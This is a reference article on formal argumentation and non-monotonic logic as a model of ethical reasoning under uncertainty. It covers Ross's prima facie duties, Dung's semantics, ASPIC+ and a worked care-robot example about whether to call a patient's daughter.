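# Argumentation as a model of common-sense ethical reasoning in uncertain environments

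## Rules with exceptions and agents with incomplete knowledge

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence in which a reasoner builds arguments from rules and facts, records which arguments attack which, and works out which of them can be accepted. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, the computer scientist Sanjay Modgil treats arbitration between conflicting pieces of information as central to this work. Such conflicts are common in ethics. Nearly everybody accepts rules like "keep your promises" and "help people who are hurt", but also knows that these rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict. The people applying them also seldom have all the facts.

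Reasoning under these conditions is *defeasible*, meaning that its conclusions are justified for now, but the reasoner may have to withdraw them on learning more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Aristotle already distinguished the exceptionless generalizations of science from everyday ones that hold only "for the most part". In a later example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, the fact that a thing looks red is a good reason to believe that it is red, until one learns that all the light in the room is red. The thing may still be red, but its looking red is no longer evidence that it is.

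### Monotonic logic and the penguin

Classical logic, the system that Frege, Russell and others built in the decades around 1900 and that most university courses teach, has no room for such withdrawals. Once a conclusion follows from some premises, it goes on following no matter what anybody adds to them. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Writing $A \vdash q$ for "there is a proof of $q$ from the premises in $A$", it comes to this:

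$$\text{if } A \vdash q \text{ and } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } B \vdash q.$$

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980), one of the founding papers on nonmonotonic reasoning, gives two reasons why adding premises in classical logic never invalidates a conclusion. First, each sentence in a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences, so a proof from $A$ is also a proof from any set $B$ that contains $A$. Second, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model of the premises, where a model is (roughly) a possible circumstance that makes them all true. Extra premises can only rule out models, so the conclusion is still true in those that remain.

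In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Everyday reasoning can work differently. Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. When they then hear that Tweety is a penguin, they drop that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird. A logic in which adding premises can remove a conclusion is called *non-monotonic*.

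Forcing the same story into classical logic does real damage. Suppose the premises are that all birds fly, that all penguins are birds, that no penguin flies, and that Tweety is a penguin. It follows that Tweety flies and that Tweety does not fly. One might hope to live with a small local contradiction about one penguin, but in classical logic a contradiction has no local effects. Take any sentence at all, say "the moon is made of cheese":

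1. Tweety flies.
2. So either Tweety flies or the moon is made of cheese. (An "or" sentence is true if one of its halves is.)
3. But Tweety does not fly.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

Logicians call the inference from a contradiction to any conclusion *explosion*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument for it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Explosion matters in practice because computers routinely hold inconsistent information, through typing errors or conflicts between sources, and no general procedure can find every hidden contradiction. Paraconsistent logics block explosion, but a reasoner still needs a way to decide whether Tweety flies.

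People treat "penguins are birds" as a *strict rule*, one that always holds, and "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" as *defeasible rules*, which hold unless there is reason to the contrary. When the two defeasible rules conflict, the one about penguins takes precedence, because penguins are a kind of bird and more specific information overrides more general information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this the Specificity Principle, and it settles many textbook cases.

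Specificity does not settle every conflict between rules. In another stock example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are generally pacifists, and Republicans generally are not. Neither group is a subset of the other, so specificity cannot determine which rule applies. Most moral conflicts resemble the Nixon example rather than the penguin example. A promise to a friend is not a special case of an injury to a stranger, so something other than specificity has to decide between them.

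### Why nobody can list the exceptions

Writing every exception into the rule would keep classical logic, but it is impractical. For example, birds fly if they are not penguins, kiwis, ostriches, newly hatched or set in concrete. McCarthy met this difficulty when he tried to write down common sense for a computer program, and named it the *qualification problem*. In his example, one can use a rowboat to cross a river if it has oars and rowlocks, and if these are unbroken and fit each other. The list soon becomes so long that the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of a requirement it omits.

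Even a complete list of exceptions would be of limited help. To use the classical rule "birds that are not penguins, kiwis or ostriches fly", a reasoner must first prove that Tweety is none of these. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove this, and so cannot conclude that Tweety flies. The defeasible rule lets the reasoner conclude that Tweety flies unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

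McCarthy illustrated the point with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat rowboat. He imagines a listener who proposes walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When the puzzler excludes bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter, then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. In classical logic, the listener is correct. Ordinary reasoners, however, assume that a boat works unless the known facts imply that something prevents it. If they are later told that the boat leaks, the solution fails, even though this new information is consistent with everything in the puzzle.

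McCarthy objected to handling such cases with probabilities, for example by treating a bridge as merely unlikely. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a story before they think of bridges and sea monsters, let alone assign probabilities to them. This seems right about where a reasoner has to start, but it is a weak argument against using probabilities later, once the reasoner has thought of the possibilities and some of them matter.

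### Duties that give way

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) treats it as common understanding that ethical rules, too, are default rules, meaning rules that tolerate exceptions. The standard philosophical account, which is older than any of the logics, comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident, or help its victims, by breaking the promise. He thought it plain that the person should do so, and was interested in why.

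Kant held that certain duties, including promise-keeping, admit no exceptions in favour of duties like relieving distress, which gives the wrong answer in the accident case. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. His theory gives the right answer there, but Ross thought it made promises far too easy to break. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and some other act would produce 1,001 units for someone to whom one has promised nothing. On Moore's theory, one ought to break the promise for the extra unit. Ross thought only a much greater disparity could justify breaking the promise.

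Ross held that there are several basic duties, none of them absolute. He listed keeping faith, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others, but did not claim that the list was complete. Each is a *prima facie duty*, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross compared these duties to forces in physics. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but how the body actually moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

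Unlike the conclusion that Tweety flies, which is dropped entirely when she turns out to be a penguin, an overridden duty keeps some of its force. Ross observed that someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to help at an accident rightly feels some compunction and now has a further duty to make it up to the friend. (Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has had notorious difficulty with such *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise from the breach of another obligation.) A formal model that deletes the losing rule therefore gets the action right but leaves out the compunction and the further duty, which Ross considered part of the moral situation.

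Ross also declined to give a formula for which duty wins when duties conflict. He thought the duty not to injure people was more stringent than the duty to do them good, and that keeping a promise normally outweighs benevolence, unless the good to be done is large enough. He held that the verdict in a particular case is only ever a considered opinion, and compared it to judging the beauty of a poem. Many of the formal systems need someone to supply a ranking of rules as input, and a ranking fixed in advance is cruder than the case-by-case judgment Ross described.

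The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that general rules guide moral reasoning at all. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but if people are enjoying someone else's suffering, their pleasure counts against the act, rather than counting for it and being outweighed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning, the logician John Horty responds that in so far as general rules do guide practical reasoning, the reasoning must be defeasible. Rules can still be useful on this view, but a designer has to foresee such reversals or find a way to learn about them.

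### Three things an agent may not know

Even a perfect ranking of duties would leave the agent short of knowledge, and its ignorance comes in kinds that call for different treatment.

*Factual uncertainty* is not knowing what is the case. A judge in a contract dispute has to rule based only on the facts the parties chose to present, even though an undisclosed circumstance might void the contract. More investigation can reduce this kind of uncertainty if there is time.

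*Outcome uncertainty* is not knowing what an action will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes its main example from Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though it is the one drug she knows is not the best. If she chose the act most likely to be best, she would prescribe B or C, with an even chance of killing the patient. Jill's uncertainty is factual, and a label identifying the drugs would resolve it. Often no such information is available. Ross pointed out that almost any act will in time contribute to good or evil for many people, in ways the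 agent cannot foresee.

*Moral uncertainty* is not knowing which moral theory or ranking of duties is right. A diner may know everything about how a farm treats its animals and still be unsure how much animals' interests count. Some philosophers think one should handle this doubt much as one handles doubt about facts. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Andrew Sepielli calls this position "moral uncertaintism" and considers several objections to it, including the difficulty of comparing values across rival theories.

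### A care robot and a telephone

One small case will serve to compare the formalisms. It is an illustration made for this reference and describes no real product. A robot looks after a patient who lives at home, and it has to decide whether to telephone her daughter. It has four rules:

- d1: An alarm from the bed sensor normally means that the patient has fallen.
- d2: If she has fallen, the robot ought to call her daughter.
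- d3: If she has asked for privacy, the robot ought not to call her daughter.
- u: If the sensor is faulty, d1 does not apply.

Rule d2 ranks above rule d3. The ranking has to be explicit because the situation is of the Nixon type. Having fallen is not a special case of wanting privacy, so specificity cannot determine which rule takes priority.

At first the robot knows only that the patient has asked for privacy. A sensible person in its place would not call, since d3 applies and nothing opposes it.

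Then the alarm sounds. She has presumably fallen, so there is now a reason to call as well as a reason not to. The reason to call is stronger, so a sensible person would call. Her request for privacy still stands, like the promise to Ross's friend, and it would be decent to apologize later. If d1, d2 and d3 were instead exceptionless classical conditionals, and "ought not to call" were simply the negation of "ought to call", the robot's premises would become contradictory when the alarm sounded, and it could derive any conclusion from them.

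Finally, before anyone has called, the robot learns that the sensor is faulty. The alarm no longer indicates anything, so the robot has no reason to call, and the sensible conclusion is again to respect the request for privacy. The conclusion has changed from not calling to calling and back again, although the robot has only gained information. No monotonic logic can reproduce this. d3 prevails because the reason against it no longer applies, not because d3 has become stronger.

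The last step is open to doubt. A broken sensor works like Chisholm's red light. It removes a reason to believe that the patient has fallen without giving any reason to believe that she is safe. A person in the house would go and look, but the four rules don't give the robot that option. Staying silent is not neutral either. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machines with built-in ethics, notes that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. The rules also don't cover whether the call would bring help or just frighten the daughter, and they assume that safety outranks privacy, which the patient might dispute. Of the three kinds of uncertainty, they address only the factual kind, and only roughly.

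Several families of logic can be used to derive a verdict from such rules. Formal argumentation turns the rules into arguments and works out which arguments survive attack. Deontic logic adds operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that" to an ordinary logic. Default logic, which Ray Reiter published in 1980, adds rules that allow a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. Defeasible logic distinguishes strict from defeasible rules and resolves conflicts between them with a priority relation. In answer set programming, as Dyoub and colleagues explain, the programmer writes rules with conditions that the program may safely assume to be false, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that fit the rules. Logics of action, such as the situation calculus of McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, describe how the world changes when an agent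 acts.

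## How arguments are built and judged

To get a verdict from the robot's four rules, a reasoner first has to build the arguments and find the conflicts between them, then decide which arguments to accept. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that one can study the second step on its own. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) treats each argument as a dot and each attack as an arrow from one dot to another, and works out which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together. The theory does not depend on what the arguments are about. Dung also showed that several older logics fit this pattern, and most later work on argumentation builds on his theory.

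ASPIC+ lets a designer build arguments from rules instead of starting with arguments whose contents are unspecified. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, stress that it is a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself. The designer chooses the language, facts, rules and priorities. ASPIC+ then defines what counts as an argument, an attack and a defeat, which produces a graph of the kind Dung described.

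### From rules to arguments

The facts make up the *knowledge base*. Some are *axioms*, which nothing can attack, and the rest are *ordinary premises*, which are open to challenge. Rules are either strict, written with a plain arrow (→), or defeasible, written with a double one (⇒). For the robot, let the facts be axioms, since it has no doubt that the alarm sounded or that the patient asked for privacy, and let all four rules be defeasible:

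$$
\begin{aligned}
d_1 &: \text{alarm} \Rightarrow \text{fallen} \\
d_2 &: \text{fallen} \Rightarrow \text{call} \\
d_3 &: \text{privacy} \Rightarrow \neg\text{call} \\
u &: \text{faulty} \Rightarrow \neg d_1
\end{aligned}
$$

Here "call" is short for "the robot ought to call" and "¬call" for "the robot ought not to call". These are not strictly negations of each other, since the robot might be free to do either, but the procedure works as long as they conflict. The conclusion of u is a sentence about a rule. In ASPIC+, a defeasible rule can have a name that appears in other rules, so an argument can have the conclusion that d1 does not apply.

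The definition of an argument is recursive. Any fact is an argument for itself. If some arguments have the conclusions that a rule requires, then applying the rule to them gives a new argument for the rule's conclusion. Leaving aside the one-line arguments, the robot can build these:

- A: the alarm sounded, so she has fallen, so the robot ought to call.
- B: she asked for privacy, so the robot ought not to call.
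- C: the sensor is faulty, so d1 does not apply.

The part of A that runs from the alarm to the fall is itself an argument, called a *sub-argument* of A.

This stage is monotonic, since new facts let the robot build more arguments but never destroy an old one. Hunter (2018) makes the general point in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* that the logic inside the arguments can be monotonic, because the reasoner accepts or withdraws conclusions when it evaluates the arguments against each other. After learning about the faulty sensor, the robot still has argument A but no longer accepts it, and can show a puzzled relative both A and the reason for rejecting it.

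### Rebutting, undermining, undercutting

An argument *rebuts* another if it attacks the conclusion of one of its defeasible steps, as A and B do to each other. It *undercuts* another if it attacks a defeasible step itself, as C does to A at d1. Like Chisholm's red light, C only breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. An argument *undermines* another if it attacks an ordinary premise. The robot has no ordinary premises, but suppose the request for privacy were one, and the robot had picked it up through a microphone. If the recording suggested that the voice came from the television, this would undermine B.

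Strict steps in an argument cannot be attacked. In an example of Modgil and Prakken's, someone believes that John was in Holland Park this morning and infers, by a strict step, that he was in London. Jan then reports having met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. It makes no sense to accept that John was in the park but deny that he was in London, so Jan's report has to count against the belief about the park. Later, John turns out to be a suspect in a robbery in the park, and Jan turns out to be his friend. This undercuts the step from Jan's testimony to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam, so the belief about the park can be accepted again.

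*Assumption-based argumentation* does without defeasible rules by adding to each rule a premise that things are normal. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, describe it as having rules that cannot be attacked, a set of assumptions, and for each assumption a sentence called its *contrary*. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption that the other uses. For the robot, d1 becomes "if the alarm sounds and the sensor works, she has fallen". "The sensor works" is an assumption, and "the sensor is faulty" is its contrary. Rule d3 gets the assumption "nothing overrides her privacy", whose contrary is "the robot ought to call". If d2 gets no assumption that B can attack, A beats B without any separate ranking. Baldi and colleagues use assumptions to represent general ethical principles,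 and propose the resulting arguments as a model of prima facie duties.

Both encodings give the robot the same verdicts. Modgil and Prakken prefer to keep defeasible rules because people jump to conclusions and then argue about them. Using assumptions instead makes the designer write down what each rule takes for granted. This is informative for d1, but for d3 the only assumption is "nothing overrides this duty", which restates the original difficulty.

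### Which attacks succeed

An attack that succeeds is a defeat, and whether it succeeds can depend on priorities. ASPIC+ takes a preference ordering over arguments, written $X \prec Y$ when $Y$ is strictly preferred to $X$. If $X$ attacks $Y$ at the sub-argument $Y'$, then

$$X \text{ defeats } Y \iff X \text{ undercuts } Y', \text{ or } X \not\prec Y'.$$

A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails only if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker. For now, we compare A and B by their last rules. A ends with d2 and B with d3. Because d2 ranks higher, A defeats B, but B does not defeat A.

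Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of priorities, which is reasonable because a rule's strength does not matter in a case where the rule does not apply. But the outcome then depends heavily on the premise that the sensor is faulty. If the robot's only evidence is a dubious error code, the designer should make "faulty" a defeasible conclusion from that code. A successful self-test can then rebut that conclusion, and priorities will help determine whether the rebuttal succeeds.

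The definition compares the attacker with the sub-argument it attacks, not with the whole opposing argument. This prevents the robot from accepting an argument while rejecting one of its steps. Suppose the robot's camera shows the patient standing, and a rule d4 leads from this to "she has not fallen". Let d4 rank above d1 but below d2. If the robot compared the camera argument with the whole of A, the attack on A would fail because A ends in the stronger rule, d2. The same attack would succeed against the sub-argument for the fall. The robot would then believe that she had not fallen, but accept that it ought to call because she had. Modgil and Prakken report that simpler systems, which apply preferences to whole arguments regardless of where they conflict, do violate consistency in this way.

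### Which arguments survive

Everything is now in place for Dung's theory. The robot has a set of arguments and a relation of defeat between them. (Dung called the relation "attack", because the 1995 theory has no priorities.) A set $S$ of arguments *defends* an argument $X$ if, for every argument that defeats $X$, some member of $S$ defeats that argument in turn. On this basis Dung defines several kinds of set:

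- A set is *conflict-free* if no member defeats another member.
- It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- It is *complete* if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete set.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it.

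There is always exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty. To find it, let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends, and apply $F$ over and over, starting from the empty set:

$$\varnothing,\quad F(\varnothing),\quad F(F(\varnothing)),\ \ldots$$

For a finite set of arguments this comes down to a simple routine:

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
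3. Accept every argument whose defeaters are all among the rejected ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

When the robot knows about the alarm, the request and the faulty sensor, C defeats A and A defeats B. Nothing defeats C, so the robot first accepts C and rejects A. A was B's only defeater, so the robot then accepts B, a step called *reinstatement*. In symbols, $F(\varnothing) = \{C\}$ and $F(\{C\}) = \{B, C\}$, and applying $F$ again adds nothing. The table leaves out the one-line arguments and the sub-argument for the fall.

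| What the robot knows | Defeats | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | none | {B} | do not call |
| request, alarm | A defeats B | {A} | call |
| request, alarm, faulty sensor | C defeats A, A defeats B | {B, C} | do not call |
| request, alarm, but no priorities | A and B defeat each other | empty | none |

The verdicts in the first three rows match those a sensible person would reach in the robot's place. The last row has the same structure as the Nixon case. Without a ranking, A and B defeat each other, so the routine has nothing to start from and the grounded extension contains neither. The two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, are both stable. The robot still accepts that the patient has fallen, because nothing attacks that sub-argument, but it reaches no verdict on whether to call, and a machine that does nothing without a verdict would leave her on the floor.

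A reasoner with several extensions can be *sceptical* and accept only what belongs to all of them, or *credulous* and accept what belongs to at least one. Baldi and colleagues instead treat the extensions as the horns of an ethical dilemma, which they think the machine should present for a person to resolve. This suits a hospital ethics committee better than a robot alone with an injured patient at night, when nobody may be available to decide.

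Modgil explains how a game between a proponent and an opponent can also decide an argument's status. The proponent puts forward the argument, the opponent replies with a defeater, and the proponent has to defeat that. If the argument is B, the opponent plays A, the proponent plays C, and the opponent has no answer. The game also shows why the grounded extension is so cautious. If there are no priorities and the sensor is working, the proponent of B can answer A only by playing B again, which the game for the grounded extension forbids and the game for preferred extensions allows.

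### The last link or the weakest

Comparing A and B by their last rules is only one option, and the choice can change the outcome. Suppose the designer ranks all the robot's rules, with d2 above d3 and d3 above d1. The *last-link principle* compares only the final defeasible rule of each argument. A ends with d2 and B ends with d3, so A wins and the robot should call. The *weakest-link principle* compares all the uncertain elements of each argument. When both arguments start from axioms, as here, an argument is weaker if it contains a defeasible rule that ranks below every defeasible rule in the other. A contains d1, which ranks below d3, so B wins and the robot should not call.

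The original ranking put d2 above d3 but left d1 unranked, which is not enough even for the weakest-link principle. Under that principle, B would be weaker than A only if d3 ranked below both d1 and d2. Because d1 is unranked, neither argument is stronger, and the robot cannot choose between them, just as if it had no priorities.

Modgil and Prakken discuss a case of this form. A professor is snoring in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the librarian may deny access to people who misbehave, but not to professors. With the corresponding ranking, the professor is denied access under the last-link principle but not under the weakest-link principle. Some researchers prefer the last link here because the conflict is between two rules about access, and the rule about what counts as misbehaviour has no bearing on it. In other cases, the weakest-link principle seems more intuitive.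 Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, Scottish people tend to like whisky, and fitness lovers tend not to. If the first rule is the weakest, the conclusion that a fitness lover born in Scotland likes whisky should be weak too. The usual advice is therefore to use the last link for legal and moral rules and the weakest link for empirical ones.

The advice does not help the robot much, because argument A combines an empirical rule, d1, with two moral rules, d2 and d3. Under the last-link principle, a sensor that often goes off by mistake gives as strong a reason to call as the sight of the patient on the floor, provided nothing attacks d1. The weakest-link principle takes account of the poor evidence, but only by comparing the reliability of a sensor with the importance of a request for privacy, and it is hard to say what it means for one to rank above the other. Most ethical decisions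 in practice mix facts and duties like this. Putting both kinds of strength on one scale looks like a mistake. ASPIC+ does not require it, since the designer may supply any ordering of arguments, but the designer then has to work out what that ordering should be.

### John, the married bachelor

A bad choice of rules or definitions can make an argumentation system produce nonsensical conclusions. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, found this while working on the original ASPIC system. In their example, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so presumably he is married. He often stays out late with his friends, so presumably he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, he has a wife if he is married and does not if he is a bachelor.

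The arguments for "he has a wife" and "he has no wife" defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. But nothing attacks "he is married" or "he is a bachelor", since neither sentence is literally the negation of the other. The system therefore accepts that John is both married and a bachelor, but reaches no conclusion about whether he has a wife. The same could happen with duties. If the robot had one argument for staying beside the patient and another for fetching a neighbour, with strict rules that staying means not leaving the house and fetching means leaving it, it would accept both duties but reach no conclusion about leaving.

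Caminada and Amgoud proposed three *rationality postulates* that any rule-based argumentation system should satisfy. *Direct consistency* requires that the accepted conclusions never include both a sentence and its negation. *Closure* requires that they include everything that follows from them by strict rules. *Indirect consistency* requires that applying the strict rules to them never produces a contradiction. The conclusions about John satisfy only direct consistency. Donald Nute's defeasible logic has the same problem with the John example. A system by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor handles that example correctly but fails when two presumptive conclusions jointly rule out a known fact. A system by Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari handles that case but fails on an example where the conflict arises only from four conclusions together.

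Caminada and Amgoud's repair has two parts. The first adds the *transpositions* of every strict rule, so "if married, he has a wife" also gives "if he has no wife, he is not married". The evidence of late nights now supports an argument that John is not married, and the ring supports one that he is not a bachelor. This is enough to keep both "he is married" and "he is a bachelor" out of the grounded extension. Preferred extensions could still contain both, because the original system allowed "he is a bachelor" to rebut the strictly derived conclusion that he is not. The second part therefore rules out rebuttals of strictly derived conclusions. With both changes there are two sensible preferred extensions, one in which John is married with a wife and one in which he is a bachelor without one.

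Caminada and Amgoud warn against letting arguments use every inference of classical logic as a strict rule, because this brings back explosion. Someone could combine the argument that Nixon is a pacifist with the argument that he is not, derive the negation of any sentence, and so attack an unrelated weather forecast. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) mentions two additional postulates, non-interference and crash resistance, which concern self-defeating arguments that interfere with unrelated ones, and leaves open when ASPIC+ satisfies them.

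Modgil and Prakken consider the original postulates and a fourth, which requires anyone who accepts an argument to accept its sub-arguments too. They show that ASPIC+ satisfies all four if the axioms are consistent, the strict rules include their transpositions (or have an equivalent property), and the preference ordering meets some mild conditions, which the last-link and weakest-link orderings both do. The care robot has no strict rules, so it meets these requirements easily. The guarantee is useful, but the postulates are a minimal standard. Caminada describes them as a necessary requirement that prevents absurd results without securing good ones. For example, a robot with the four rules could avoid contradicting itself by accepting no arguments at all.

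### The cost of an answer

The grounded extension is quick to compute. Each round of the routine either accepts at least one more argument or stops, so $n$ arguments need at most about $n$ rounds. No known method for computing the other kinds of extension always avoids a search of exponential length, and a set of only 30 arguments has over a billion subsets. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether it belongs to every preferred extension is harder still, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking a set proposed as a counterexample is hard, since one has to confirm that no larger admissible set contains it. Wallner (2014), in *Complexity results and algorithms for argumentation*, calls it a "harsh reality" that almost all reasoning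 tasks for such frameworks are intractable.

These are worst cases, and software often does much better. Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues (2014) broke the hard problems into a series of easier ones and passed these to a SAT solver, a highly optimized program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. In their first experiments, this approach outperformed the existing systems. A household robot with a few dozen rules should have no difficulty, though the number of arguments can be a bigger problem than the number of rules. For example, a line of reasoning with ten steps and two alternative rules for each step can be completed in 1,024 ways.

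### Too many semantics

Researchers call a criterion for picking out extensions a *semantics*. The choice of semantics makes no difference for the robot with its priorities. Dung proved that a graph in which no chain of defeats goes on forever has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite graph meets this condition if it has no loops, so the semantics can pick out different extensions there only when arguments defeat each other in a circle, as they do in any moral conflict that the priorities don't settle.

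The grounded and preferred extensions can differ, as in a case where a nurse's note records that the patient took her evening pill at eight, but the patient says she took it at nine. These two arguments defeat each other, but on either account she has had the pill, so each also defeats the robot's argument for giving her one now. That argument defeats the argument for keeping the pillbox locked. Every argument has at least one defeater, so the routine has nothing to accept at the start, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one with the nurse's time and one with the patient's, and both include keeping the box locked. Most people would agree with keeping it locked. A more suspicious person would object that at least one of the reports is wrong, and if both are, the patient misses her dose.

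Another problem with stable extensions is that there may not be any. A single argument that defeats itself, and that no other argument defeats, is enough to prevent one. Many logicians took the lack of a stable extension as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base. Dung disagreed, and gave the example of three people trying to pair off, each of whom loves the next in a circle. No arrangement among them is stable, even though the description of their situation is correct. An agent that relied on stable extensions could be left without a verdict on anything because of a loop like this in an unrelated matter. Preferred extensions always exist, so a couple who love each other can still marry, whatever happens among the three.

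Dvořák (2012), in *Computational aspects of abstract argumentation*, describes a "plethora" of proposals for deciding which sets of arguments are coherent. Some researchers have stopped using sets. Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, rank arguments from most to least acceptable. In their approach, an attack weakens an argument without eliminating it, and the number of attackers matters a great deal. The weakening resembles Ross's view that an overridden duty keeps some of its force, although giving B a lower rank does not by itself establish a duty to apologize to the patient.

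The second feature, that the number of reasons does not matter, is morally contentious. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, adopt it deliberately, using ASPIC+ and the grounded extension for decisions by machines in shared homes. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that many smaller objections from other people do not outweigh one person's serious objection. A utilitarian would add the smaller objections together. Choosing a semantics for an ethical machine therefore means taking a side in this dispute, intentionally or not.

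## Why argumentation was proposed as a model of common sense, and how people reason in experiments

Argumentation gives the care robot sensible verdicts, but other logics can too. Its supporters usually also claim that it is close to the way people think. This might mean only that people argue, which nobody doubts. It might mean that people accept the arguments that are acceptable under one of Dung's semantics, which psychologists can test. Or it might mean that people and machines ought to reason this way, which experiments alone cannot settle. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

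### Conflicting reasons

Modgil points out that people withdraw a conclusion when new information conflicts with it or with an assumption behind it. Resolving the conflict means working out which side prevails, as people do when they argue.

There is mathematical support for this view. Dung and others proved that for several existing non-monotonic logics

$$\Delta \mathrel{|\!\sim}_L \alpha \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Delta \mathrel{|\!\sim}_{(a,s)} \alpha .$$

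On the left, $\alpha$ follows from the information $\Delta$ in the logic $L$. On the right, a reasoner of type $a$ (sceptical or credulous) accepts an argument for $\alpha$, built from $\Delta$, under some semantics $s$. Modgil's list of such logics includes logic programming, Reiter's default logic, a system by the philosopher John Pollock and two by Gerhard Brewka.

These results show that argumentation is very general, but they are weak evidence that it is the right model of common sense. Wherever the equivalence holds, argumentation and the logic it reproduces give the same conclusions, so no example about Tweety or the robot could favour argumentation. Any advantage has to lie in the reasoning steps, which people may find easier to follow and challenge. Modgil extends the equivalence to dialogues in which each party argues from its own beliefs. The winning claims are then those justified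 by everything said so far, but only if the parties play "logically perfectly" and make every relevant move the rules allow. Real people forget things and get tired, so they may not meet this condition.

### Priorities that change with the situation

Soldiers normally obey their officers, but they should not obey an officer who has committed treason. Kakas and Moraïtis (2003), in *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, use cases like this to argue that an agent in a changing environment cannot rely on a fixed ranking of its rules. They let the agent derive its priorities from further rules. *Role priorities* rank the ordinary rules according to who is involved, and *context priorities* rank the role priorities in special circumstances.

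In their main example, a colleague asks an employee for some object. One ordinary rule is to give people what they ask for, and another is to keep what one needs oneself. The priorities are:

- R1: A request from someone of higher rank outweighs one's own need.
- R2: One's own need outweighs a request from a competing department.
- C1: If the object is for a joint project, R1 outweighs R2.
- C2: If one's own need is urgent, R2 outweighs R1.

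The employee's decision changes as more facts come in:

| What the employee learns | What decides the matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| someone from a competing department wants the object | no reason to refuse | give it |
| the employee needs it too | R2 | keep it |
| the colleague is of higher rank | R1 and R2 conflict | either |
| the object is for a joint project | C1 | give it |

The agent settles disputes about priorities the same way it settles disputes about what to do, by attack and defence. This would suit the care robot. Instead of a fixed ranking of d2 above d3, one role priority could put safety first for patients who live alone, and another could put privacy first for patients who can decide for themselves. A context priority could then favour safety if the patient has hit her head. The designer still has to list exceptions such as the head injury, but can now add one without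 rewriting the other rules.

Kakas and Moraïtis use the same method to give agents personalities, by ranking the five kinds of human need that the psychologist Abraham Maslow distinguished. The method can represent any personality, which makes it useful for engineers but means that psychologists can learn little from it about how people decide.

Their other addition is *abduction*, the search for assumptions that would support a given conclusion. If the employee does not know whether the two departments compete, the employee can work out that refusing would be justified if they did, and then find out whether they do. The care robot had no reason to check anything under the four rules alone. With abduction, when the alarm sounds, it could work out that "Do not call" would be justified if the sensor were faulty, and that it should therefore test the sensor.

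Abduction can also be misused. Kakas and Moraïtis describe an agent that "wants to find a way to refuse the request" and looks for assumptions that would let it. People do the same when they make excuses. An assumption found this way is a good reason to investigate, but not to act.

### Reasons without probabilities

People often have to act without the numbers that probability theory requires. Fox (2003), in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief*, uses medicine as an example. Doctors seldom know precisely how common a disease is among their patients or how often it produces a given symptom, and sometimes they do not know which diseases to consider. They can still give reasons for and against a diagnosis.

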